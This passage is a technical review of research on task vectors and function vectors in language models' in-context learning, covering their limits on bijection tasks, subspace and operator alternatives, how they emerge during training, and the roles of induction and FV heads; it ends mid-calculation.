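The results for familiar tasks are weaker evidence for retrieval than they appear. Yan and colleagues define a task's vector as an average hidden state over many prompts. An average of more and more antonym pairs could approach that point even if the model stored no vector for antonyms. They also built the space from the familiar tasks alone, which gives those tasks an advantage. A fairer comparison would build the space without one familiar task and check whether that task's hidden states still lie mostly inside it.

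The effect of demonstration order distinguishes between the accounts better. If the examples are independent draws from one task, the probability of each task does not depend on their order. Pure retrieval therefore gives no reason for later demonstrations to count more, whereas averaging with causal attention does. The evidence from Llama favours averaging, although a model that retrieves tasks imperfectly could also give recent evidence too much weight.

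Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 32 first-person statements, some typical of a psychopathic persona and the rest typical of a persona interested in science. The model's coefficient rose nearly linearly with the share of psychopathic statements. This looks more like an average than a choice between two personas, unless the model also gives some probability to people with both traits. If the model were choosing between the two, and each statement doubled the odds of its own persona, then 24 statements for one and 8 for the other would give odds of 2¹⁶ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1, and almost all the probability would be on one persona.

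Other evidence favours retrieval. A word such as "translate" has no obvious source in a sum of French and English words, but a stored representation of translation could contain it. Averaging alone also doesn't explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The accounts may therefore describe two methods that a language model uses together, as the small models did. Retrieval would matter most for tasks common in training, while combining the examples would matter most for rules the model has to work out from the prompt. A direct test would be to suppress the space of familiar tasks in a pretrained model and check whether it can still perform unfamiliar ones. Yan and colleagues ran this test only in their small models, and their evidence from pretrained models is observational.

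## Tasks that one vector cannot carry

If the averaging account is right and a task vector works like one demonstration, it should fail on any task that one demonstration cannot specify, however many examples went into it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives a family of such tasks from its linear-attention model and tests Llama on them.

### Why one demonstration is not enough

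In the linear model, a single demonstration with input Xβ and output Yβ gives this estimate of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs:

W′ = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

As in the earlier example with two demonstrations, every prediction is a multiple of Yβ, so all outputs lie on one line. In other words, W′ has rank one.

A task that swaps x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) has a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its rank is two because its outputs, y and x, lie on different lines. If the model keeps the two demonstrations x → y and y → x separate, it can recover the matrix exactly, as yxᵀ + xyᵀ. A vector that averages them with equal weights holds only the pair (0.5, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.5). For the query (1, 0), this gives (0.25, 0.25), an equal mixture of x and y that doesn't show which one is the answer.

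A rank-one matrix can perform only two kinds of swap. If it sends x to y and y to x, both vectors must lie on its output line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The task is then either copying (y = x) or reversing the sign (y = −x).

### Tasks that run in both directions

To build language tasks of this kind, the researchers combined a mapping with its inverse and called the result a bijection task. An example is "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". Every query has one correct answer, but the direction depends on the query. They tested Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. Each cell below gives the accuracy of ICL, then of the task vector:

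| Task | Forward | Backward | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Present to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Present to past | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |

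The first row shows the limit most clearly. ICL is perfect throughout, while the vector works for each direction alone but scores only 55% on the combined task. With the vector, the model can find the right letter but picks the case almost at random, much like the mixture (0.25, 0.25) above, which favours neither item. The results also fit the two exceptions. The vector scores 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms, where ICL scores 83%. But antonyms count as the case y = −x only if the model represents "happy" and "sad" as roughly opposite vectors.

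ICL is also much less accurate in the lower rows, so part of the vector's failure comes from the prompt, where ten demonstrations split between two directions leave only about five for each. But the vector's accuracy falls further than ICL's. On the eight bijection tasks other than copying and antonyms, it was 51–67% of ICL accuracy, compared with usually 84% or more on the single directions.

The failure is real, but the rank-one explanation, taken literally, also rules out tasks that one vector can carry. A rank-one matrix could not map "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" unless the representations of the two capitals lay on the same line, yet the vector gets one-way uppercasing right 91% of the time. The later layers of a language model evidently do more than one step of linear regression.

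The vector may mainly encode a type of output, such as "a capital letter". This looser explanation fits the same results, and the features found in task vectors already suggested it. The output type is enough for a task that maps in only one direction. In a bijection task, the type depends on the query, so a fixed vector can at best indicate both types at once. Copying and antonyms still work because one rule covers every query.

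The retrieval account predicts the same failure. If the model has no stored vector for "swap the case", its hidden state could fall between the vectors for uppercasing and lowercasing, and the model would choose between the cases almost at random. Bijection tasks therefore show a limit of single vectors but don't establish how the model forms them.

### Inserting several vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several should act as several. The researchers tested this by keeping some demonstrations in the prompt and overwriting the state of every arrow. With N demonstrations there are N + 1 arrows, and each received a different vector, taken from its own prompt with ten demonstrations. On bijection tasks, Llama 13B scored:

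| Demonstrations kept in the prompt | ICL | Vector at last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

Keeping four real demonstrations raises the single vector's score by about 20 points, while the extra vectors add only another two, and only about one across all tasks. In Pythia 12B the gains from extra vectors were smaller still, 0.9 points on bijections and 0.3 overall. The method can't show whether several vectors could carry a bijection without demonstrations, because a zero-shot prompt has only one arrow to overwrite.

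The earlier comparison between task vectors and single demonstrations comes from the same experiment. Averaged over all tasks, one vector in a zero-shot prompt scored 72.3%, one ordinary demonstration 58.1% and two ordinary demonstrations 72.9%. By this measure, a vector made from ten examples is worth about two of them. (The comparison flatters the vector slightly, since its scores come from whichever layer did best, and ICL has no layer to choose.)

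The vector's advantage shrinks on bijections. Its accuracy of 50.7% falls between the results for one and two demonstrations, and in Pythia 12B it did about as well as one demonstration (42.3% against 41.9%). A single demonstration shows only one direction, so it doesn't help with queries in the other direction. The vector comes from demonstrations of both directions but still gains little from them. This fits the predicted limit, but the vector also did no better than one demonstration on knowledge tasks, where there is no particular reason under the theory to expect this.

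Yang reports that vectors trained directly by gradient descent are more accurate than extracted ones, so when an extracted vector fails on a task, a single trained vector may still succeed.

### Negation

A single vector fails on a bijection because the rule changes with the query. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested a rule that stays the same but depends on sentence structure. In "I do not call customer service often", "not" is the negation cue, and "call customer service often" is its scope, the part that it negates. They made function vectors and task vectors from ten demonstrations in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B, and counted only sentences that the model got right with the demonstrations in the prompt.

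The vectors recovered about 90% of ICL performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 when the task was to find the cue, but between 0% and 50% when it was to find the scope, depending on the model and the answer format. Replacing the hidden state generally worked better than adding a function vector.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest two causes: the answers often run to several tokens, and the models may not learn the concept of scope from examples. Answer length is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-J's vectors also had minimal effect when the task was to give only the last word of the scope. ICL was also poor in that format, with GPT-J scoring 24.5% and Qwen3 32.6%, compared with 56.9% for a simple baseline. The models may therefore have learned little of the rule from the examples, leaving little for a vector to carry.

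I would not read too much into the high scores on cues either.

The dataset contains only the cues "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that made "not" more likely could score well without helping the model find the cue in the sentence.

### Ordered relations with many demonstrations

More demonstrations should help if the problem is too little evidence about the rule. Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) gave models up to 150 demonstrations in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*. A prompt might list 1 < 2, 2 < 3 and so on up to 20, then ask whether statements involving larger numbers are true. Other versions used binary numerals, or divisibility instead of "less than".

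Accuracy mostly levelled off or fell. On "less than", Llama 3 and Mathstral stopped improving after about 115 demonstrations, and on divisibility GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped after about 40. Some of this flattening occurs because accuracy is measured as a cumulative average, which changes less as results accumulate.

Dutta and colleagues explain the plateau with an argument similar to the rank-one argument. If each demonstration adds a rank-one update to what attention computes, k demonstrations give a total rank of at most min(k, d), where d is the length of the hidden state. After d demonstrations, further demonstrations can add nothing new. A small transformer with d = 16 stopped improving at around 16 demonstrations. But Llama 3 8B has a d of 4,096, so the bound cannot explain a plateau at 115 demonstrations.

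They also extracted task vectors from prompts with 10 to 100 demonstrations and plotted them with t-SNE. Vectors from up to 30 demonstrations formed fairly separate clusters. With more demonstrations the clusters began to overlap, from about 40 for "less than" and about 60 for divisibility. The vector apparently stops changing much, as an average would once it had settled. ICL stopped improving too, and the researchers only plotted these vectors and didn't insert them, so the experiment doesn't show that the vector lacked anything ICL had.

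### A subspace in place of one direction

If one direction cannot represent a task, several together might. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for such a set of directions, called a subspace, in Llama 3 8B. They used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. At layer 30 of 32, they kept the directions in the final token's hidden state that varied most closely with the output-layer vectors of the correct answers. The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, and 73 directions captured 98% of this shared variation.

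They then ran each query twice, once with correct demonstrations and once with corrupted ones, and copied part of the first state into the second:

h ← h_corrupt + P(h_clean − h_corrupt)

P keeps only the component inside the subspace. Copying that component raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, which closed 79% of the gap to the model's 66.0% with correct demonstrations. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions did not change accuracy. In Qwen2.5 7B, copying 45 of 3,584 dimensions closed 84% of the gap. The subspace worked less well when the demonstrations had to indicate whether to translate into French or Spanish. Copying 92 dimensions then closed 41% of the gap, while copying the full state closed 72%.

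The comparison doesn't include a single direction, so these numbers don't show how much one would miss. Each insertion still copies one vector, and the 73 dimensions describe how these vectors differ between relations and queries. If every relation had one fixed vector, 34 dimensions would be enough for all of them, so the rest must reflect differences between queries within a relation.

Those differences may well be the answers. Both runs contain the same query, layer 30 is close to the output, and Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to answer tokens. The copied component could therefore carry the answer "Cairo" rather than the task "name the capital". Hendel and colleagues prevent this leak by using a dummy query. In a further test, states from one relation redirected the model's answers about the same entity in another relation. This worked 59% of the time with the learned subspace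 and 2% of the time with a random subspace of equal size. The choice of directions therefore matters, but a leaked answer would produce the same result.

The remaining dimensions can also affect accuracy. The researchers took the part of the demonstrations' effect that lay outside the subspace and added only that part to a zero-shot run. Accuracy was 39% with one demonstration and 58% with 12. With only the part inside the subspace, accuracy reached about 66%.

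### Longer answers and reasoning

Tikhonov and colleagues concluded from their Alpaca tests that complex tasks rely on several vectors for different subtasks. Xiong and colleagues give up the single vector altogether. Their task operator turns the identity u = wu′ + b, which describes how demonstrations change the output of one attention head, into a procedure:

1. Run the model on 32 queries with the same eight demonstrations, and record w and b for every head.
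2. Average them over the queries. Each fixed token of the template gets its own average, while the tokens of the query share one and the tokens of the answer share another.
3. On a zero-shot prompt, replace each head's output u′ with wu′ + b, and keep doing so at every token the model generates.

The stored numbers are fixed, but the result depends on the query because w multiplies the head's current output. The tests included reversing sequences, removing duplicates from sequences, and solving mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH500, for which the model writes out its reasoning.

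| Model and task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reverse | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B, remove duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH500 | 19% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 0% | 6% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, remove duplicates | 0% | 2% | 2% | 28% | 38% |
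| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 38% | 41% | 42% | 76% | 80% |

Single vectors recovered little on most of these tasks. In Qwen3 8B, the function vector for removing duplicates was the exception, averaging 56% over ten random draws of demonstrations. A long answer therefore does not always prevent a single vector from working.

The mathematics scores are harder to interpret. Without demonstrations, Qwen3 8B did worse on GSM8K than the smaller Qwen3 4B (59% against 75%), so demonstrations may help partly by showing a suitable answer format rather than by improving reasoning. On MATH500, demonstrations barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, so there was almost no gain for any method to recover.

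#### What the single vector misses

Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the operator in Qwen3 4B to see which ones mattered. Corrections at the template tokens alone were enough for translation and uppercasing, but with only those corrections the score fell from 39% to 8% for reversing and from 17% to 9% for removing duplicates. Reversing depended more on corrections at the query's tokens, and removing duplicates depended more on corrections at the generated tokens. A standard task vector acts on one template token, the separator before the answer, so it makes no corrections at the query's tokens or the generated ones.

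They also kept only w or only b at the template tokens, and in both cases accuracy dropped to zero on all five lexical and algorithmic tasks. This is probably because the operator's many corrections depend on each other and fail when half of them are missing, rather than because fixed additions can't perform these tasks. In the same model, an ordinary function vector, which is also a fixed addition, scored 95% on uppercasing.

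In Llama 3.1 8B, the operator stores about 132,000 numbers for each position it covers, compared with 4,096 for a task vector, and some of its advantage may come from that. Another option, Adaptive Task Vectors, trains a small language model to generate a new vector for each query. On the task of removing duplicates in Qwen3 4B, this method scored 3% with eight training examples and 27% with 128, while the operator scored 17% with eight.

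Operators become less reliable when they are extracted from long prompts. As demonstrations accumulate, they take up nearly all of a head's attention, so w approaches zero and the correction becomes noisy. On the tasks of reversing and removing duplicates in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy first rose with the number of demonstrations and then fell. Extracting one operator from each batch of eight demonstrations and averaging the operators removed the decline.

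## When task vectors appear during training

Researchers can learn what a task vector does from a finished model, but they have to observe training to learn when the vector became usable and how the model handled the task before then. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* by training a small transformer on tasks so simple that its errors indicate which method it is using.

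### Learning four hidden tasks

Each prompt in this experiment is a regression problem. The inputs are lists of 16 random numbers, and the output is

y = w · x + noise

Each prompt has new weights w, but only four of the 16 are nonzero. Their positions form one of four possible sets, which do not overlap. That set is the hidden task, which the model has to infer from up to 20 demonstrations.

Inferring the task makes the problem much easier. In a smaller version with four positions, either the first two or the last two are active. If the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 2, the first weight is 2, so the first pair is active and the last two weights must be zero. That leaves one unknown weight, whereas a model that did not use this pairing would have three left to find. In the full problem, a model that infers the task can predict well after about four demonstrations, while one that does not may need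 as many as 16. How quickly the error falls as demonstrations are added therefore indicates whether the model infers the task.

The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. During training, the loss on task 1 fell abruptly around epoch 10 (an epoch here is a fixed number of training steps). The loss on the other three tasks fell in two smaller drops, around epochs 10 and 40. Han and colleagues examined the hidden states of layer 5 at three points:

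| Point in training | Hidden states | Method that fits the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Early | All four tasks mixed | 16-dimensional regression |
| Around epoch 20 | Task 1 separate, tasks 2–4 mixed | 4-dimensional regression for task 1 |
| Last drop in loss | All four tasks separate | 4-dimensional regression for every task |

The early method resembles LASSO, a form of regression that favours solutions with many zero weights. It uses the fact that most positions are inactive, but not that the active ones come in four fixed sets.

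All four tasks are equally hard, so nothing in the data explains why the model learned task 1 first. The order probably depends on the random starting weights. In one of three repeat runs, the losses on all four tasks fell together, so the model doesn't have to learn them at different times. With six tasks and 24 positions, the model took about 100 epochs to learn the first task, 200 to learn the second and 300 to tell the other four apart.

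### Patching at two points in training

Hidden states can form clusters even if later layers do not use those states. To test whether later layers use them, Han and colleagues averaged the layer-5 states over prompts from one task and patched the average into prompts from the same task or another one. They ran this test around epoch 20 and again at the end of training.

| Source of the average | Effect around epoch 20 | Effect at the end |
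|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own task | Loss slightly lower or unchanged | Loss clearly lower |
| Another task, both among tasks 2–4 | Loss slightly lower or unchanged | Loss much higher |
| Task 1 into tasks 2–4, or the reverse | Loss much higher | Loss much higher |

Around epoch 20, inserting the average vector for task 3 into a prompt for task 2 did no harm, because the vectors for both tasks still triggered the same method. By the end of training, the task 3 vector triggered the wrong method for task 2, and the number of different vectors that the later layers could use had grown from two to four.

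Han and colleagues use "task encoding" to mean forming a separate representation of a task, and "task decoding" to mean using that representation to choose a method. They conclude that the two emerge together and depend on each other. This is plausible, because later layers cannot treat task 1 differently until its representation is separate, and a separate representation doesn't help much until they do. But patching at two points is too coarse to show whether one starts slightly earlier.

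Yan and colleagues saw a similar separation develop between familiar and new tasks in their small models. Early in training, hidden states for new tasks lay largely within the space of the common tasks' vectors. They gradually became nearly orthogonal to it, but only in models trained on many rare tasks. Models trained on a greater variety of rare tasks switched earlier to the method that also works on new tasks.

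### Tasks that stay mixed

Tasks do not always separate, even in a model that has learned them. In one test, Han and colleagues used eight tasks in two groups of four. One group used the first eight input positions and the other group used the last eight, and the active positions of tasks within a group overlapped. The loss fell steeply around epoch 5, just as the hidden states of the two groups moved apart. Within each group, the tasks had the same loss curve, and their hidden states were still mixed at the end of training.

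The researchers suggest that language models may treat related tasks in natural text in the same way. The feature described earlier, which translations from English into different languages share, may be an example. A vector for one task could then partly trigger a related one.

Hidden states for different tasks can also stay mixed if one method solves all the tasks. Han and colleagues trained a transformer on linear regression, sparse linear regression, quadratic regression and a version of linear regression whose output bends at zero (leaky ReLU). The model learned all but quadratic regression, yet the hidden states for different types overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time suggested that the three learned types depended on the same heads. In the experiment with four hidden tasks, by contrast, different tasks depended on different heads.

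This case is less certain than the one with overlapping positions. Removing any single head had little effect, so it is hard to tell whether the types share heads. An appendix also contradicts the paper's main account. It describes the mixture as linear, cubic and sinusoidal regression and reports clearly separate clusters. If the main account is right, a model can be good at several tasks without forming a vector for each, because it does not need to distinguish between them.

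### Measuring how well a model separates tasks

In language models, researchers cannot usually infer the method from the errors. Han and colleagues therefore measure the separation of hidden states directly, with a score called task decodability (TD). They compute it for one layer as follows:

1. For each task, collect 100 hidden states from the token just before the answer and label them with the task.
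2. Take one hidden state and find its ten nearest neighbours among all the others, from every task.
3. Predict the task that is most common among these ten.
4. Repeat this for every hidden state. TD is the share of correct predictions.

As a formula,

TD = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ẑ = z]

Here D is the set of hidden states tested, z is the true task, ẑ is the predicted task, and 1[ẑ = z] is 1 if the two tasks match and 0 otherwise. The researchers compute TD at every layer and use the layer where it is highest.

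They applied it to two sets of six tasks. In the first set, the model has to find the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the second, it has to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operator. For AND, which gives 1 only where both inputs have a 1, a demonstration could be "11010, 01110 → 01010". Each set also has a "Null" task with random answers, which shows what the hidden states look like when there is no rule to find.

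Suppose a hidden state from an AND prompt has ten nearest neighbours, of which seven are from AND, two from OR and one from NOR. The predicted task is AND, which is correct. A hidden state from an XNOR prompt (XNOR gives 1 where the two inputs match) might have four neighbours from Null, three from XNOR and three from XOR, so the prediction would be Null, which is wrong. If the prediction is correct for 90 of the 100 AND states and 30 of the 100 XNOR states, TD is 0.9 for AND and 0.3 for XNOR. With seven tasks in the pool, guessing would give a TD of about 0.14.

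In Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations, TD averaged 0.68 on the word tasks and 0.43 on the binary tasks. AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters when the prompt had enough demonstrations, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with Null. Tasks with a higher TD generally had higher ICL accuracy, and the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same trend.

TD also correlated with how much a vector could change the model's answers. When Han and colleagues patched in the average hidden state for the correct task, accuracy rose by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks such as AND and nouns, but only by about 2% on tasks that overlapped with Null. Patching in the average for Null lowered accuracy by up to about 15% on the well-separated tasks and up to about 6% on the overlapping ones.

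### Task decodability in OLMo-7B

Han and colleagues also measured TD and ICL accuracy on training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, from step 1,000 to step 500,000. The two rose together, but more gradually than in the small model. The researchers suggest the rise was gradual because a language model learns many tasks at once. Averaging over tasks could also hide sudden changes in individual ones.

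The correlation is weak evidence that better separation causes better performance, because almost anything a model improves at during training will correlate with accuracy. Han and colleagues also did not insert vectors at these checkpoints, so the results do not show when the vectors became usable. Separation does not guarantee usability, since Li and colleagues found that a classifier can identify the task from tokens whose hidden states have almost no effect when inserted.

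High TD does not guarantee high accuracy either. Stating the task in the prompt raised TD on the word tasks from 0.68 to 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B, but accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 34.4%. On the binary tasks, stating the operator raised TD from 0.43 to 0.90 and accuracy from 26.2% to 57.2%. Some of the increase in TD may come from the wording of the prompts, since the binary tasks were already easy to tell apart in the first layers. Accuracy can also improve with no change in TD, as happens when only the last layers receive further training.

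A TD score also depends on the tasks being compared. A model could easily score close to 1 on a set that combined AND with French translation, because the inputs look so different. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using similar tasks that a model could confuse.

### Induction heads and FV heads in Pythia

TD measures the hidden state as a whole, so it cannot show which parts of the model produce the separation. For language models, the best evidence on this comes from studies of attention heads, and induction heads were the first candidates.

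An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the previous token was. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, the induction head finds the token that came after the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, beyond literal copying. Copying alone cannot answer "dark →" with "light" if "light" is not in the prompt, so an antonym task also needs another mechanism, and FV heads are an obvious candidate.

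Yin and Steinhardt scored both kinds of head throughout training. For the induction score, they feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again, and measure how much attention a head a pays to the right place:

S_I = Σ_i a(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Here r′_i is the i-th token of the second copy, and r_{i+1} is the token that followed it the first time. The score is the sum divided by the head's total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1, and is averaged over 1,000 sequences. In the shorter sequence "dog, pen, sky, dog, pen, sky", an induction head at the second "dog" should attend to the first "pen". If the head places 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on the right tokens from the second "dog", "pen" and "sky", its score is 0.8.

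A head's FV score measures how much its average output on a task raises the probability of the correct answer on a shuffled prompt. This is the causal indirect effect that Todd and colleagues use to rank heads. Yin and Steinhardt average it over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt.

They computed both scores at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. These step counts are approximate because they come from only eight checkpoints.

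ICL accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the FV heads did. The models could therefore do some in-context learning for thousands of steps before any head had a high FV score. They may have used a different method at first, or the score may miss early FV heads because replacing one head at a time may not change a weak model's answer much.

#### From induction head to FV head

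Many heads that ended training as strong FV heads began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were similar to those of heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the opposite direction, since the heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

No head changed from an FV head to an induction head, but this is not very informative because FV scores are low in the whole model until around step 16,000. The induction heads are already established by then, so a head had little chance to start as an FV head and later become an induction head. The change from induction to FV head is more interesting, and Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for it.

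One possible explanation is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, the model first learns to copy, which is simple and helps somewhat with in-context learning (ICL), and some of these heads then develop into the more effective FV heads. This fits the order of events, the falling induction scores, and the finding that removing induction heads with low FV scores from a trained model does little harm to ICL, at least in larger models. But it does not explain why some FV heads never had a high induction score.

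The other explanation is that FV heads combine induction with some other function. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided between several uses, not because they stop doing induction. This would explain why induction and FV scores remain correlated in fully trained models. In seven of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads did not overlap, but in most models FV heads still had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. If this explanation is right, however, FV heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them still lowered ICL accuracy substantially.

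The first explanation therefore has somewhat better support, but these observations cannot show whether a model needs induction heads before it can develop FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test, but took away most of the reward for copying instead of removing heads. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out the training loss on any token that an induction head could predict, meaning one that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "New York" appears twice, for example, the second "York" does not count toward the loss.

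Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens for 19,900 steps, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens.

| Measure | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Completing repeated random sequences, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose induction score ever passed 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that need a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
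| Same tasks, correct answer never in the demonstrations | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Masking the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact (93.5% at step 5,000), so the effect came from which tokens were masked, not from having less training signal.

HAPAX greatly reduced copying, but the model still learned tasks such as naming capitals and forming past tenses. The last row is the fairest comparison because it excludes cases where the correct answer appears in the demonstrations. This happens often in tasks with few possible answers, such as sentiment, and a model can score well by repeating the answer. In that row, the HAPAX model did better than the normal one, and the two models acquired the ability at about the same time. FV heads also formed in the HAPAX model and mattered for its performance on these tasks.

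This makes it unlikely that a model needs the usual burst of induction heads before it can develop FV heads. Many FV heads may still start as induction heads in normal training, where copying is useful early on. HAPAX did not eliminate induction completely, and a few weak induction heads could be enough for FV heads to begin developing.

A stricter version, which also masks repetitions of similar tokens, reduced copying further. It scored 12.8% in the comparison without repeated answers, below the normal model's 15.1%. This version masks 52.5% of all tokens, so it may have scored lower because it lost other useful training signal. The main results come from one random start, though two further runs showed similar trends. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, including antonyms, where both models scored below 3%.

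The experiment also helps explain why induction heads once seemed central. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In normal training, this measure jumps when induction heads appear. Şahin and colleagues found that the jump disappears when they count only tokens that copying cannot predict. With HAPAX, the original measure got worse over training, although the model learned tasks from demonstrations. The jump therefore mostly shows when a model learns to copy.

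### The order in which models learn tasks

In the small regression models, tasks with overlapping hidden states also had the same loss curves. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar link in language models, using 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as forming a plural or naming a capital city. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as translating a word and then writing it in uppercase.

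The study tracked accuracy in models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The paper's text gives the number of models as nine, but its comparison of learning orders covers ten.

A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80%. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models generally learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally harder and combined tasks.

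The agreement depends on how learning is defined. The average correlation fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best accuracy on the task, and to 0.50 when it was 80%. This is partly because a model whose accuracy peaks at 4% passes the first threshold at 2%, which is little evidence that it can do the task.

The model usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 of 76 cases, however, it learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. All three involved giving the first letter of a word.

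#### Predicting a learning curve from vectors

Liu and colleagues then tested whether tasks with similar vectors also have similar learning curves. They call the vectors function vectors, but they used averaged hidden states for every model except OLMo 2 13B, because these performed better in their selection tests. For OLMo 2 13B, they used the outputs of selected attention heads.

They left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy throughout training from the curves of the other tasks. The method, kernel ridge regression, gives more influence to tasks with similar vectors. The similarity of tasks i and j is

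K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

If the distance between two vectors is σ, their similarity is 0.61. If it is 3σ, the similarity is only 0.01, so the second task has almost no influence. With k for the similarities between the left-out task and the others, K for the similarities among the others, and y_t for their accuracies at time t, the prediction is

â(t) = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ y_t

The term λI keeps the prediction from relying too heavily on small differences between vectors.

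The researchers predicted 26 combined tasks in this way. R² measures how well the shape of the predicted curve matches the real one, and the error is the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points. Four of the nine models scored as follows:

| Model | R², all other tasks | Error, all other tasks | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.68 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Crystal 7B | 0.68 | 13.3 | 31.5 |
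| OLMo 2 7B | 0.77 | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.84 | 9.9 | 24.2 |

In OLMo 2 7B, the prediction for translating French into English capitals had an R² of 0.99 and an error of 1.7 points, but R² was only 0.51 for English into French capitals. Predicting from simple tasks alone increased the error in every model, by 13.5 points on average. The curves of combined tasks therefore share something that the simple tasks do not capture.

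A high R² is fairly easy to get here, since most learning curves rise and R² doesn't measure differences in level. The average curve of all the other tasks might also give a high R², and comparing the two R² values would show how much the vectors add.

The method also has limited use for forecasting. Liu and colleagues build each vector only from prompts the model answers correctly, so they cannot make one for a task the model has not yet begun to learn. Their results link a task's vector to how the model learned the task, but do not show when the vector formed. Finding out when it formed would require extracting a vector at each checkpoint and testing whether it works on a zero-shot prompt.

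## How depth, width and model size change task vectors

The OLMo and Pythia checkpoints show how individual models change during training. Researchers can also compare trained models of different shapes and sizes, though the results look contradictory at first. In small transformers trained on one family of tasks, adding layers makes task vectors weaker. But among the pretrained models for which Todd and colleagues report average scores, the largest had by far the most effective function vectors.

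### A small model trained only on regression

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2. Their standard model has three layers with four attention heads each and a width of 64, which means that its hidden states are 64 numbers long. Every prompt is a linear regression problem. Each input x is a list of six random numbers, and the output is

y = w · x

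Each prompt has its own six randomly drawn weights, w. One weight has a mean of 1 and the others have a mean of 0. The outputs contain no noise, so six demonstrations are enough to work out w exactly. A prompt can contain up to 63 demonstrations.

The prompt starts with a placeholder token z, and then inputs and outputs alternate:

z, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, query

The zero-shot prompt contains only z and the query. To test for a task vector, the researchers replace the hidden state of z with that of an output token, such as y₂, from the same layer. The output token comes before the query, so its state can't contain the query's answer, and the experiment needs no dummy query.

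With the vector, the average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without any information about w. A short calculation helps to interpret these numbers. If each weight has a standard deviation of σ around its mean, a model that always uses the average weights has an expected error of

5/6 + 6σ²

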